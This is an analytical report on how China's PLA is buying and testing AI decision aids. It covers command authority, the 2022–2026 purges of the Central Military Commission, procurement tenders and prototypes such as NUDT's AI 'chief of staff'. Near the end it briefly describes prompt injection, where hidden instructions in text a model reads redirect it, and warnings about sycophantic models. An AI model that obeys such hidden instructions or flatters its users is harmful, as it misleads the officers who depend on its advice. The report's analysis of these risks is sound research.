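Headquarters could also build its preferences into the battery's software before the war, for example by leaving out any option it doesn't want junior officers to consider. A commander cut off from headquarters would seem to be acting independently while choosing only from options that someone in Beijing had approved. The PLA could therefore adopt software for cut-off units without trusting their officers any more than it does now.

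The need to avoid delay gives the PLA a strong military reason to delegate. Korayem cites estimates that, in a long-range attack on a ship, a salvo of 7 to 33 missiles might have an 80 per cent chance of hitting if the whole process of finding and attacking the ship takes 15 minutes. If it takes two hours, the attacker might need more than 100 missiles, because the ship could be anywhere in an area 64 times as large. Korayem notes that better sensors and processing have shortened these timelines, but waiting for permission still adds to them.

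Even so, the available evidence points to closer direction from the top. Korayem reports that PLA analysts recognise that centralised command is vulnerable when communications fail, but they appear to want better information for senior officers rather than looser control. He also writes that junior officers have an incentive to pass decisions upwards, because they know Beijing can see what they see and acting alone is politically risky. AI tools might bring them information faster without making them feel free to act on it.

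Some evidence counts against close direction from above. PLA doctrine leaves front-line commanders room for initiative, the theatres seem able to direct some cyber and electronic attacks, and Tirk finds that Chinese military media mention joint training by battalions more often than before. None of this shows that a battery commander may attack a destroyer without permission. But the evidence for close direction is also indirect. It consists mostly of rules and incentives, and Korayem gives no example of Beijing overruling a junior commander during an operation.

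### The purges and the empty seats

Xi appointed a Commission of seven in October 2022, himself included. The first member he removed was Li Shangfu, the defence minister, in 2023. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Commission, and Miao Hua, who had run its Political Work Department. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair* called the expulsions the largest single purge of senior officers since China's reform era. On 23 October the party made Zhang Shengmin vice-chairman of the Commission, which by then had four serving members. Zhang, a political officer, had led the military's anti-corruption body since 2017.

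On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. These were the two officers who would normally have advised Xi on a war. The military's newspaper accused them of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority under the Chairman Responsibility System, in Lin and colleagues' translation.

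The formal steps against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli took most of the year. China's legislature removed them from the state Central Military Commission in late August, according to The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), which cites the Chinese magazine Caixin. On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party and the military, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The official accusations were disloyalty and taking bribes, and military prosecutors now have the cases, according to AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026).

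The party's Central Committee met in late October and ratified the expulsion of 33 civilian and military officials, but it announced no new members to fill the Commission's vacancies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that the committee did promote Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, which had been without a military member. The Commission still consisted of Xi and Zhang at the start of December 2026, according to RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política*, so five of its seven seats were empty.

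The losses below the Commission are harder to count. In February 2026 Lin and colleagues listed 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or possibly purged. Of 52 key posts, 11 had a permanent holder, 23 had an acting one and 12 appeared to be vacant. The researchers had no information on the other six.

Several of these losses were in the offices where national decision aids would be most useful. The Joint Staff Department lost its chief and four deputies, the most of any department under the Commission, and the Joint Operations Command Center lost two leaders. The Information Support Force kept its commander but probably lost its political commissar. These losses leave fewer experienced planners to check the software's recommendations.

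The theatres may be recovering faster. The South China Morning Post identified likely commanders for all five from the command insignia that generals wore at the October meeting, according to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*. Beijing had not announced the line-up, so some of these officers may only be acting commanders.

New personnel rules could affect how all of them use software. RTP reports that the Commission has ordered continuous assessment of officers in place of occasional reviews, with rewards for loyalty, integrity and good performance. The military's newspaper has called for assessors to use inspection and audit results too. The published summary does not mention decision aids, but such software can easily record who rejected a recommendation and when. If inspectors read those records, accepting the software's advice would be the safest choice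 for an officer's career, because an officer who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will have left evidence against himself, while one who agreed with it can blame the software.

### How much damage the purges did

Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects rebuilding to be slow. In his essay for CSIS, he counts about 176 posts in the PLA's senior leadership and finds that purges have affected roughly 52 per cent of them. Officers can reach the grade of theatre commander only from the grade below, where 56 officers have also gone. He estimates that this has shrunk the pool of candidates by more than a third. Officers usually spend three to five years in one grade before promotion, so Xi must either wait or promote officers early.

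Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, agrees about the immediate disruption but is less sure that it will last. He argues in the same collection that the Commission no longer works as an effective decision-making body, but that the PLA could emerge stronger because the next generation of generals will be better educated and more comfortable with technology, and Xi may trust them more. They might also ask better questions about what a recognition model can and cannot do.

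Wuthnow is more sceptical in his longer article, *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* He compares the careers of 43 purged officers and concludes that Xi's main aim was to make the PLA readier for war, and that factional struggle explains only some of the cases. But the PLA investigates its own corruption with no outside check except Xi, and several of the bodies he set up in 2015–16 to supervise officers have lost their leaders too, so the conditions that produced the corruption may survive the purge. Nye is blunter, stating in the subtitle of *The Mountaintop Mirage* (2026) that the purges cannot produce the force Xi wants.

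These forecasts are hard to test, but past exercises offer some evidence about the short term. In 2024 the PLA began two large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events that angered Beijing. In 2025 the PLA took 19 days to begin its April exercise and 12 to begin its December one, according to Lin and colleagues. They think vacancies in the Eastern Theatre Command probably contributed, though in the companion essays for CSIS Lin accepts that the delays could have been political. Xi appointed a new commander for the theatre on 22 December 2025, and a larger and better-planned exercise began seven days later. The staff must have done much of the planning before he arrived, so the timing is at best weak evidence that his appointment made a difference.

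Routine activity has held up better. Desai, another contributor to the CSIS collection, finds that the number of exercises near the Indian border stayed roughly constant despite purges there, though he can't tell whether their quality did. Tirk expects little effect on front-line units but considerable trouble for the Commission and for theatres running complex joint operations. The exercise record fits this pattern better than it fits a general collapse. The pattern also means that the damage is greatest at the levels where officers would use software to combine the work of several services.

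### What charts and personnel lists can show

An organisation chart shows who is entitled to receive data and give orders. It suggests that a program for planning joint strikes is more likely to serve a theatre headquarters or Beijing than a fleet headquarters acting alone. Personnel changes can show that a general no longer makes decisions, but they are much weaker evidence of who has taken over. A missing chief of staff's work might fall to an acting deputy, to Xi's own office or to nobody.

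The personnel data also contain a good deal of guesswork. Lin and colleagues included nearly two-thirds of their cases partly because the officers missed meetings they should have attended. Such absences can mislead, as with Wang Qiang, a former commander of the Central Theatre Command, who went missing, reappeared and was later replaced. Official announcements often don't help. When Xi promoted two officers to general in July 2026, the English report, Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026), was one sentence long and did not name them.

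Neither kind of evidence shows what a commander is allowed to do when the software recommends an attack and he or she cannot reach Beijing. An exercise report could show this if it stated which headquarters approved a simulated strike and how long the battery waited for approval. Outsiders have to look at what the PLA tries to buy to learn which headquarters has asked for such software.

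## What the procurement documents show

The PLA advertises some of its purchases on a public website, and researchers have used the notices to work out what decision software its units want, how much they pay and who supplies it. The notices are less useful for finding out which headquarters wants the software. The published studies seldom name the buyer, and often identify it only as a military unit in a certain province.

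### How researchers found and read the requests

For the largest study, Probasco and colleagues adapted a method from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), an earlier CSET study of contract awards. The researchers first searched procurement documents for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "target recognition". They then checked the title of each match against a second list of keywords and asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, whether the document fitted their definition of "AI-related". In the awards study, a person decided only when these two tests disagreed.

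The broad definition includes hardware that could run AI, as well as the collection and labelling of data, and the title keywords include "server", "data" and "simulation". The total of more than 9,000 requests therefore covers much equipment that will never be used for decision support. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), from Datenna, a company that sells data on China, counts only 1,617 tenders since 2020, because its analysts searched for two Chinese words meaning roughly "smart" and "intelligence". The totals differ mostly because of these choices, so neither is a good measure of how much AI the PLA buys.

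The same OpenAI model translated the requests into English. Probasco and colleagues then read a large subset of the requests themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals. They left most requests for robots, vehicles, satellites and computer chips to later studies.

The study sensibly does not count requests by task. One notice was for a system to support "fire and reconnaissance" across several domains, with fast and reliable communications for a "collaborative tactical cloud". That request could count as decision support, targeting or communications. The collection also mixes early announcements of planned purchases with formal tenders, so a single purchase may appear twice. Without counts by task, the study cannot show what share of the requests concerns decision aids, or whether that share is growing.

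### Decision support at three levels

At the strategic level, PLA units asked for software that forecasts world events from public sources. One request was for a program to tabulate when, where and how certain types of event happened, and predict what would come next. Others were for software to combine news, social media and business data to anticipate political tension or natural disasters, and display the results on maps. Another was for a set of large AI models that would work together on video, images, speech, text and code.

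Even good software struggles to forecast rare events usefully. Suppose a program catches 95 per cent of imminent attacks and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of ordinary days. If the true chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, only about 1 alarm in 100 will be real. An opponent could also plant false evidence. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, a summary of an essay by Probasco and her co-authors, describes their concern that militaries might flood social media with false signals to deceive each other's software. A mistaken forecast of an attack could influence a much bigger decision than whether to sink one ship, even though forecasting software selects no targets and is far from being an autonomous weapon.

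The evidence is thinnest for operational commanders, the officers who plan campaigns. Probasco and colleagues mention at least one request for software to help them with "programmatic planning" in response to major events in China or abroad. The phrase could mean anything from filling in a checklist to drafting a campaign plan. The command reforms gave the theatres an obvious use for joint planning software, so the scarcity of requests for it in these documents is surprising. The PLA may buy it through classified channels.

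Two tactical requests are more specific. In one, a PLA unit wanted software that would use a target's location to correlate intelligence from several sources automatically. This is the fusion step in the ship example, where a ferry and a destroyer were mistakenly merged into one track. Location is a useful clue, but software that gave it too much weight would make that mistake more often.

The other request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). One operator spending 15 seconds on each aircraft would need at least 20 minutes for a single round of decisions. The operator could realistically set a task and some limits for the whole group, but software would have to make most of the choices within those limits. Probasco and colleagues do not specify whether the aircraft would carry weapons. If the aircraft were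 armed and chose their own targets within the operator's limits, the system would be an autonomous weapon.

### Software before and after the order to fire

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps. Probasco and colleagues found that most targeting requests concerned the first three: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, and tracking it. The table gives examples from their study.

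| Step | What PLA units asked for |
|---|---|
| Find | Software that detects camouflaged people, or recognises submarines from sonar |
| Fix | Software that recognises targets by combining photographs, satellite radar images and video |
| Track | Software that follows ships using several kinds of sensor |
| Choose the weapon and the moment | No specific example in the study's account of targeting |
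| Engage | Software that helps missiles tell targets from background clutter, or helps torpedoes home in |
| Assess | Software that measures damage to structures from drone images |

At the fourth step, a commander would normally decide whether to attack. Most of the software would be used before then and determine what the commander sees, as in the ship example.

The fifth row is a separate problem for human control because software inside a missile or torpedo works after a person has given the order. The software may only keep the weapon on the ship the commander chose, or it may select a target itself from several ships. The description in the table could fit either version.

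Translation makes some of the other requests ambiguous. The Chinese word 目标 means both "target" and "object", and 目标检测 is the ordinary engineering term for detecting objects in an image, whether they are tanks or bicycles. McFaul and colleagues translate it as "object detection". Probasco and colleagues acknowledge the problem in requests about space, where they also could not always tell whether an "algorithm" involved AI. When a request was unclear, they looked for clues such as a demand for data precise enough to guide a munition. Some of the requests they counted as targeting may still have been for surveillance or basic research.

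Some of the maritime software could make mistakes less likely. Many requests were for models of normal shipping traffic based on data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which most ships broadcast their position, course and speed. In the ship example, such a model might show that the supposed destroyer was following a ferry's usual route. It would help less in a war, when captains may switch off their transmitters or broadcast false positions.

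### What small budgets and short schedules imply

Many requests gave the supplier only three to six months after signing the contract to finish the work. Probasco and colleagues infer from these schedules and the small budgets that the PLA may not expect much from any one project.

McFaul and colleagues found 2,090 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 that disclosed a price. The awards totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. With that money and six months, a supplier could probably adapt an existing recognition model to a new camera or connect a language model to an archive of documents. It would struggle to record a year of ocean noise or test how tired officers respond to bad advice. The schedules therefore suggest prototypes, and they leave little time for the testing that human control depends on.

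A small contract can also be for one part of a larger system. The Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, which describes itself as China's first research institute for command automation, won $1.5 million for "general-purpose support modules" for a big-data application. It won another $5.1 million for an information system that aggregates and applies big data. Neither contract title shows which decisions the finished system would support. A cheap data-fusion module could be used in a laboratory demonstration or a theatre command centre, and its price alone does not show which.

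### Who wins the contracts

Many suppliers are private, but state-owned companies receive most of the money. McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 award notices and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that did not report state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the universities and research institutes.

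However, the private companies' contracts had a disclosed value of $100.8 million, compared with $242.9 million for the state-owned companies' contracts. The state-owned companies' contracts averaged about $747,000, more than four times the private average. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the conglomerate that owns the Nanjing institute, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

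The researchers classified companies as private based on the companies' own descriptions, and they believe many of these companies have informal ties to the state. The most successful private company by this definition was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. It was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that played a key part in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. In 2021, iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in the subsidiary, but the new owners included iFlytek executives.

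One of iFlytek Digital's contracts was for an "auxiliary decision-support system" (某辅助决策系统). This is unusually direct evidence that the PLA has chosen a supplier for a decision aid. But the title begins with 某 ("a certain") and omits both the user and the decisions involved. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the defence industry, won a similar-sounding contract in January 2024. It received almost $167,000 to develop a system for "intelligent decision control" by people and machines together.

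The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent. (The study gives 16 per cent, which does not match its own totals.) The disclosed value of the contracts rose by 12.5 per cent. These figures cover only public contracts, so part of the increase could reflect a greater willingness to publish.

A wide range of suppliers gives the PLA access to civilian expertise but complicates testing. In the ship example, one company might write the fusion software, another the recognition model and a third the planning program. Each program could pass its own tests, yet the combined system could still recommend with high confidence that the PLA attack a ferry. Somebody in the PLA would have to test the whole chain, and the award notices do not identify who.

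### DeepSeek in the tenders

The PLA's more recent requests often mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models others can download and run on their own computers. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents over about six months that explicitly called for tools built on these models. They are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement website carries every day. Private companies won most of the contracts.

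Much of this spending was on equipment. Most of the five projects listed in the journal edition of the Jamestown Foundation's (2025) article are for servers or computing power. An officer could use the same server to summarise a supply report or to compare ways of attacking a ship, so the military could equip a headquarters for decision support without stating that purpose in any procurement notice.

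*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an analysis by McFaul and Bresnick that the Emerging Technology Observatory published in April 2026, describes more specific uses. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system that could translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Most of that is ordinary staff work, although flight-path analysis and image comparison could feed directly into targeting. Another request was for a system that would use DeepSeek to help command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick argue for limits on China's access to American chips, and they chose examples that support their case, including a request for sixteen restricted Nvidia processors. They acknowledge that their documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

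Reuters partly confirmed the pattern. Its journalists saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that referred to a rival model from Alibaba, according to *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, NDTV's syndicated copy of the investigation. They could not verify all the tenders Cheung had seen or establish whether suppliers had built all the products.

Tenders that name DeepSeek are also weak evidence about whether the company itself was involved, because contractors can install its published models without its help. An American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. The company did not respond to requests for comment.

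Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, which sells computing hardware, won one of the largest DeepSeek-related contracts that Cheung and Lau found. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for falsifying bidding documents, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), a copy of an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun. Sun concludes that the number of contracts is a poor measure of capability. The ban shows that PLA buyers caught at least one dishonest bidder, but checking a company's paperwork is easier than checking whether its software gives sound advice.

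### Human approval, overrides and logs

None of these studies reports a tender that requires human approval of the software's recommendations, a way to override them, or a log of who accepted or rejected them. Such clauses would be valuable evidence. A log would let investigators check whether a commander opened the satellite photograph before approving a strike.

The absence of safety requirements from the studies is weak evidence that the PLA does not ask for them. The researchers were looking for capabilities and suppliers, and they quote only a small fraction of the documents. Buyers may also put such requirements in technical annexes or leave them to general military regulations.

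A few documents bear indirectly on human control. One request was for software that would display network traffic to help human operators spot anomalies and make better-informed decisions. Another was for software that would respond automatically to a weakness in a network. Both concern computer security, where automatic responses are common. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for a module that analyses uncertainty in systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. Accurate information about a decision aid's uncertainty would help an officer judge when to doubt it, but it is unclear from the contract's title whether officers were meant to see the results.

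CSET's researchers may be able to answer the question better. Their search terms included the Chinese for "human in the loop", "explainability" and "traceability", but they have not published how many documents matched each one. Even those counts would need careful interpretation, because engineers also use "human in the loop" for simulations in which a person operates the controls. A matching document might describe a training exercise rather than human approval of an attack.

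### What the documents leave out

A request for a system does not show that the military has fielded it. An award is stronger evidence, because the buyer has chosen a supplier and agreed a price, but the supplier may still deliver late, badly or not at all. Dividing the number of awards by the number of requests would not give a success rate, because the two CSET studies did not match each award to its original request. A contract to maintain a named program, or to train officers to use it, would be much better evidence that a headquarters relies on it.

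The classified purchases missing from the public record probably differ from the public ones in type as well as number. CSET's researchers think the PLA uses public requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. Those companies are a natural source of translation and image recognition software. The PLA has more reason to hide a program that plans joint strikes for a theatre command, and it could buy one quietly from a state-owned company it already trusts. The public record may therefore overrepresent private suppliers and underrepresent the PLA's work on AI for its most sensitive decisions.

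Outsiders also cannot easily check the CSET team's reading of the requests. Probasco and colleagues write that the documents are no longer available online, and they do not cite individual requests because the material is sensitive, though they invite readers to contact them with questions. McFaul and colleagues print the Chinese titles of many contracts, so readers can check those translations. The three CSET publications share authors and methods, so they do not independently confirm one another. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation examined tenders separately, but their published findings mostly concern DeepSeek, drones and computing hardware. The evidence for the request to control more than 80 aircraft, and for the requests to forecast world events, is therefore one team's account of documents that few other people can read.

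## Prototypes, trials and the obstacles Chinese specialists name

Chinese engineers have also published papers on decision software they have already built. The most widely reported paper of 2026 describes an AI "chief of staff" for battalion commanders, developed at the National University of Defence Technology (NUDT), a leading PLA university. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that a team led by Huang Bo, a research scientist at NUDT, published the results on 12 March in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. Most foreign readers heard about the system from the South China Morning Post or outlets that summarised its report.

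### A digital chief of staff

The NUDT software does part of the job of a chief of staff, who sorts incoming reports and decides what the commander needs to hear. It combines a large language model with a battlefield map that changes as the fighting develops, according to La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026). Its main task is to identify *critical information requirements*, the facts on which an operation's success depends, including those nobody has found out yet.

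The developers tested the system in a simulated amphibious assault. As the landing force pushed inland, the software registered that an enemy armoured battalion was moving. It compared the movement with military doctrine and found that it lacked information about the enemy's reserves, which might be waiting in ambush. It ranked this gap as urgent and proposed using reconnaissance units to find the reserves. This took seconds, while a human staff would usually debate the question for minutes, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*.

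The language model and the map probably have different roles. The map can store positions and times, but doctrine and many battlefield reports are written in prose. A language model can connect a report of moving tanks with a passage of doctrine about where their reserves should be.

Software of this kind could strengthen human control. In the ship example, the commander had no warning that the drone and the satellite might have seen two different ships. A program that listed this as an open question would have given him a reason to wait for another satellite pass. But the list is only as good as the doctrine it is based on. If the enemy has no reserves, or keeps them in an unusual place, the software may send scouts to the wrong place and miss a more important question.

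### What the reported figures mean

The press accounts give the same two main figures, 43 per cent and 90 per cent, but disagree on what they measure. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* explains both figures differently from some of the other accounts.

| Reported result | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| 43 per cent faster | The software made decisions faster than experienced commanders (The Defense Post) | A command team acted faster than it had before (CW Pakistan) |
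| Over 90 per cent accuracy | The software identified the relevant information (The Defense Post) | The software recalled vital data despite jamming (Digi24) |
| The search for the enemy's reserves | The software assigned reconnaissance units (La República) | The software recommended sending them (Digi24) |

The first row matters because only the second version describes a test of a decision aid. A race between software and officers doesn't show how well they work together. Digi24 gives both versions in the same article. The size of the gain is also unclear. If a decision used to take ten minutes, a 43 per cent cut in time would reduce that to 5 minutes 42 seconds, but a 43 per cent increase in speed would reduce it to about 7 minutes. La República reports that response times fell by almost half, which fits the first calculation better.

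Recalling data is much easier than identifying what matters. Software can retrieve the exact position of an armoured battalion when the link went down, but the battalion may have moved since. The press accounts also give accuracy only as a percentage, without the number of questions in the test, which affects how precise the figure is. A score of 18 out of 20 would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 68 and 99 per cent, while 180 out of 200 would narrow the range to about 85 to 94 per cent.

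The third row is directly relevant to human control. If the software sent out the scouts by itself, it was exercising a little command authority rather than just giving advice, even though scouting is not an attack.

The NUDT team compared its software with five military experts, who had an average of 12 years' service and had researched amphibious warfare. Five people are enough to find out whether the system works at all and whether its suggestions seem sensible to specialists, but too few to show that it outperforms Chinese commanders in general. If the software and the experts were equally good, so that each comparison was a coin toss, the software would still beat all five about 3 per cent of the time and at least four of them about 19 per cent of the time. Experience in research is also different from experience in command. Running more simulations with the same five experts would measure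 their performance more precisely, but would not make them more typical of the officers who would use the system.

Speed also does not show that the decisions were good, since a team that quickly sent its scouts up the wrong valley would improve the 43 per cent figure. A more useful trial would give many ordinary battalion staffs the same scenarios with and without the software, plant some bad recommendations, and count how many the officers caught.

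The developers acknowledge some limits. Digi24 reports a "cold start" problem, in which the software has no baseline for a commander who is new or has no recorded history of decisions, so it may give the least help to the officers who most need it. The problem also suggests that the system adapts to each commander's past choices. If so, it could learn to neglect the same questions he does. The team has tested only conventional amphibious scenarios and has yet to adapt the system to cities and mountains. La República adds that the system relies heavily on historical data and may struggle with unprecedented situations. An opposed landing in Taiwan would be such a situation for everyone in the PLA.

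Some accounts claim that the PLA is already using the system. 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* reproduces the opening of the South China Morning Post's report, which describes the software as "reportedly deployed". CW Pakistan says more precisely that the team has embedded it in a command information platform capable of supporting battalion-level operations. That goes beyond a stand-alone demonstration, but the platform could be in a laboratory, and none of the accounts names a battalion that uses it.

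Press reports about this journal's papers also warrant caution. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported, based on another paper in *Command Control and Simulation*, that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which made one of the models, fell 11.5 per cent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputed that the paper showed any link between Baidu and the PLA. The journal belongs to a research institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned builder of warships and civilian vessels.

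### An AI commander confined to a laboratory

Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" at the PLA's Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. The senior engineer Jia Chenxing and his colleagues made it public in a paper in May 2024, two years before the chief of staff. They gave it far more authority than the chief of staff, with supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, but none outside the laboratory. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws.

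Chen explains the confinement by the principle that "the Party commands the gun". Only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA, so a machine may not lead it. The rule is mainly about political control. It would keep an AI system from starting a war without the party's permission, but it would not stop the Commission from relying on advice from software. It also sets no standard for how carefully anyone must check that advice. Chen also reports that forward units, including drones and robotic dogs, are gaining freedom to move and fire, while humans keep command at headquarters. This matches the division of authority that Yuan Yun and his colleagues proposed in 2019.

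The AI commander gives orders to simulated forces, while the NUDT chief of staff is meant to help an officer who commands real ones. The chief of staff has less authority but matters more for human control, because it is much easier to introduce without breaking the party's rule.

More recent work on war games has moved towards language models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame*, write that older programs for playing war games adapt poorly, use simplistic strategies and cost a lot to build. They propose combining a large language model with older methods, such as decision rules and reinforcement learning. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Dynamic Task Planning*, built a planner around DeepSeek-V3 that draws up an overall plan, then reassesses and updates the tasks as the game goes on. They report that it plans and follows instructions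 well. However, a war game has fixed rules and its software usually knows exactly where every unit is, so a program can play well without being able to tell a ferry from a destroyer.

Researchers at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, have worked on something closer to an officer's assistant. *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues) describes a prototype that handles several kinds of input, interprets military vocabulary and can pass instructions to crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Three members of that team also worked on a language model for a command-and-control data platform. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes that model and includes an example in which it answers a question about the usual steps in reaching a command decision. Its list begins with analysing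 the enemy and judging the situation. A cadet could find the same list in a textbook, so the example is better evidence that the model has learned military language than that it can judge a situation.

The journal received that paper in November 2024 and put it online 16 months later, in March 2026. New Chinese papers may therefore describe software that is well over a year old, and PLA engineers could have replaced a prototype before anyone outside had read about its weaknesses.

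### What has reached exercises and units

A laboratory test shows that software can work under conditions its developers chose. An exercise adds soldiers, real equipment and bad weather, though the organisers may still set it up so that the product succeeds. In routine use, a headquarters would train with the software regularly, maintain it and plan around it.

The strongest public evidence from an exercise concerns the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state-owned arms company Norinco. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the system dispatched drones during a recent PLA exercise and used their data to model the battlefield, track targets and devise strike plans. It also distributed firing information and executed follow-up strikes. The system covered almost every step in the ship example, from detection to attack.

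Norinco's product was still a decision aid if an officer approved each follow-up strike, but not if the first order to attack also let it choose and hit further targets. Defense One (2025) describes capabilities of this type as blurring the line between human oversight and machine execution. It also presents the product as one way the PLA's Information Support Force is building its network information system. That would suggest more than a one-off demonstration, but a new product's appearance in a single exercise doesn't show how many units have it.

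Companies are also selling language-model tools to military customers. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that DataExa, a Chinese software company, launched MilClaw in March 2026. MilClaw is a military version of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself. DataExa's customers include the PLA's ground force and the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, but they may not use MilClaw.

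Ordinary units still have to do a lot of practical work before new equipment is useful. In April 2026 the military's newspaper described a deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army who stayed late to solve coordination problems between crewed and uncrewed mine-clearing systems. Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* treats the story as a sign of problems in the way the PLA tests, buys and deploys equipment. These machines clear mines and do not advise commanders, but software that has to coordinate ships, aircraft and missile batteries will probably need at least as much work, and more of it will involve people from different services.

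None of these reports identifies a headquarters that uses an AI decision aid every day. Some headquarters may do so in secret, most likely with translation or image-recognition tools, because these are useful even when the rest of the system is unfinished.

### The obstacles, and which have eased

Some American experts think Chinese theorists overlook the weaknesses of AI, according to a January 2025 US National Defense University (NDU) Press study of *PLA Daily* articles. That criticism fits some *PLA Daily* contributors better than it fits China's technical specialists. In the Chinese journal articles that Bresnick reviewed in 2024, the specialists named scarce combat data, unreliable networks and sensors, opaque models, weak testing and a lack of trust in AI as obstacles. Progress since then has been uneven.

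FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that China is using detailed war games and predictive models to make up for its officers' lack of combat experience. But that software also needs combat data, where the United States has an advantage. Сизов notes that American forces used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran, so they can compare at least some of the AI's output with what happened.

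The shortage of data has become easier to work around for text. In *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, Li, Liu and Zheng (2026) call the scarcity of well-labelled military data a persistent limitation. Their method finds the names of people, organisations and places in documents, a task for which a conventional program would need many hand-labelled examples. They instead train a small general-purpose language model briefly on instructions and let it look up expert knowledge as it works. They report good results with few resources. Two of the three researchers work for a body under the Central Military Commission, so the military has a direct interest in the method. The paper's Chinese title refers only to a "specific information domain", so anyone searching in Chinese for military work could easily miss it.

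The same shortcut will not produce recordings of an enemy destroyer's radar in wartime, and it has not removed the need for careful labelling. In September 2026 the National Key Laboratory of Big Data and Decision-Making's *2026 年度开放基金指南* (2026) invited outside researchers to apply for funding on twelve topics. The laboratory is part of NUDT, the university behind the chief of staff. Five of the topics concern labelling, building, checking or managing datasets, and one responds to labelling software that cannot efficiently correct the errors it accumulates. More computing power will not remove such errors if they reach a recognition model.

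**Networks and sensors.** The ambitions in this area exceed the evidence. In April 2026, a team led by Li Fukai, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, argued for combining AI with the physics of radio waves. According to The Star's *‘New form of war’* (2026), the engineers believe this could make communications and radars far more resilient than anything in service today, which implies that existing links are not good enough. The NUDT system instead handles jamming by retaining the data it already has. That helps a battalion through a short interruption, but if the screen looks unchanged, a commander may not notice that the picture is out of date.

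**Opaque models.** Language models have made this problem less visible without solving it. An older recognition model might give an officer only a label and a score. A language model can add a fluent explanation, but the explanation may leave out what produced the answer. Open models give PLA engineers more access than a foreign company's online service would. Before DeepSeek became popular, they often built on the American company Meta's Llama, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*. Engineers can run such a model on their own computers and examine its internal numbers, but a commander can't tell from billions of numbers why the software ranks one target above another.

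The clearest progress has been in testing. In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* set out a common architecture for AI-based war games. If developers follow it, the PLA may find it easier to compare decision aids by running them through the same scenario. Chinese companies also sell tools that attack AI models to find their weaknesses. Defense One lists products from Tencent Cloud, Qi'anxin and RealAI, some of which guard against *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. An intelligence program that reads foreign news would need that protection. Such tests cover only part of the risk, because software that resists every hidden instruction could still merge reports of two different ships into one.

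**Trust.** It is hard to tell from outside whether officers have become more willing to rely on AI. Military writers still see a danger in trusting it too much, as shown by the warning about sycophantic models that Liu reported in June 2026. Too little trust could also limit a system like the NUDT chief of staff, which learns from an officer's past decisions. If he avoids the system, it has no record to learn from and stays less useful to him, so he has less reason to try it again.

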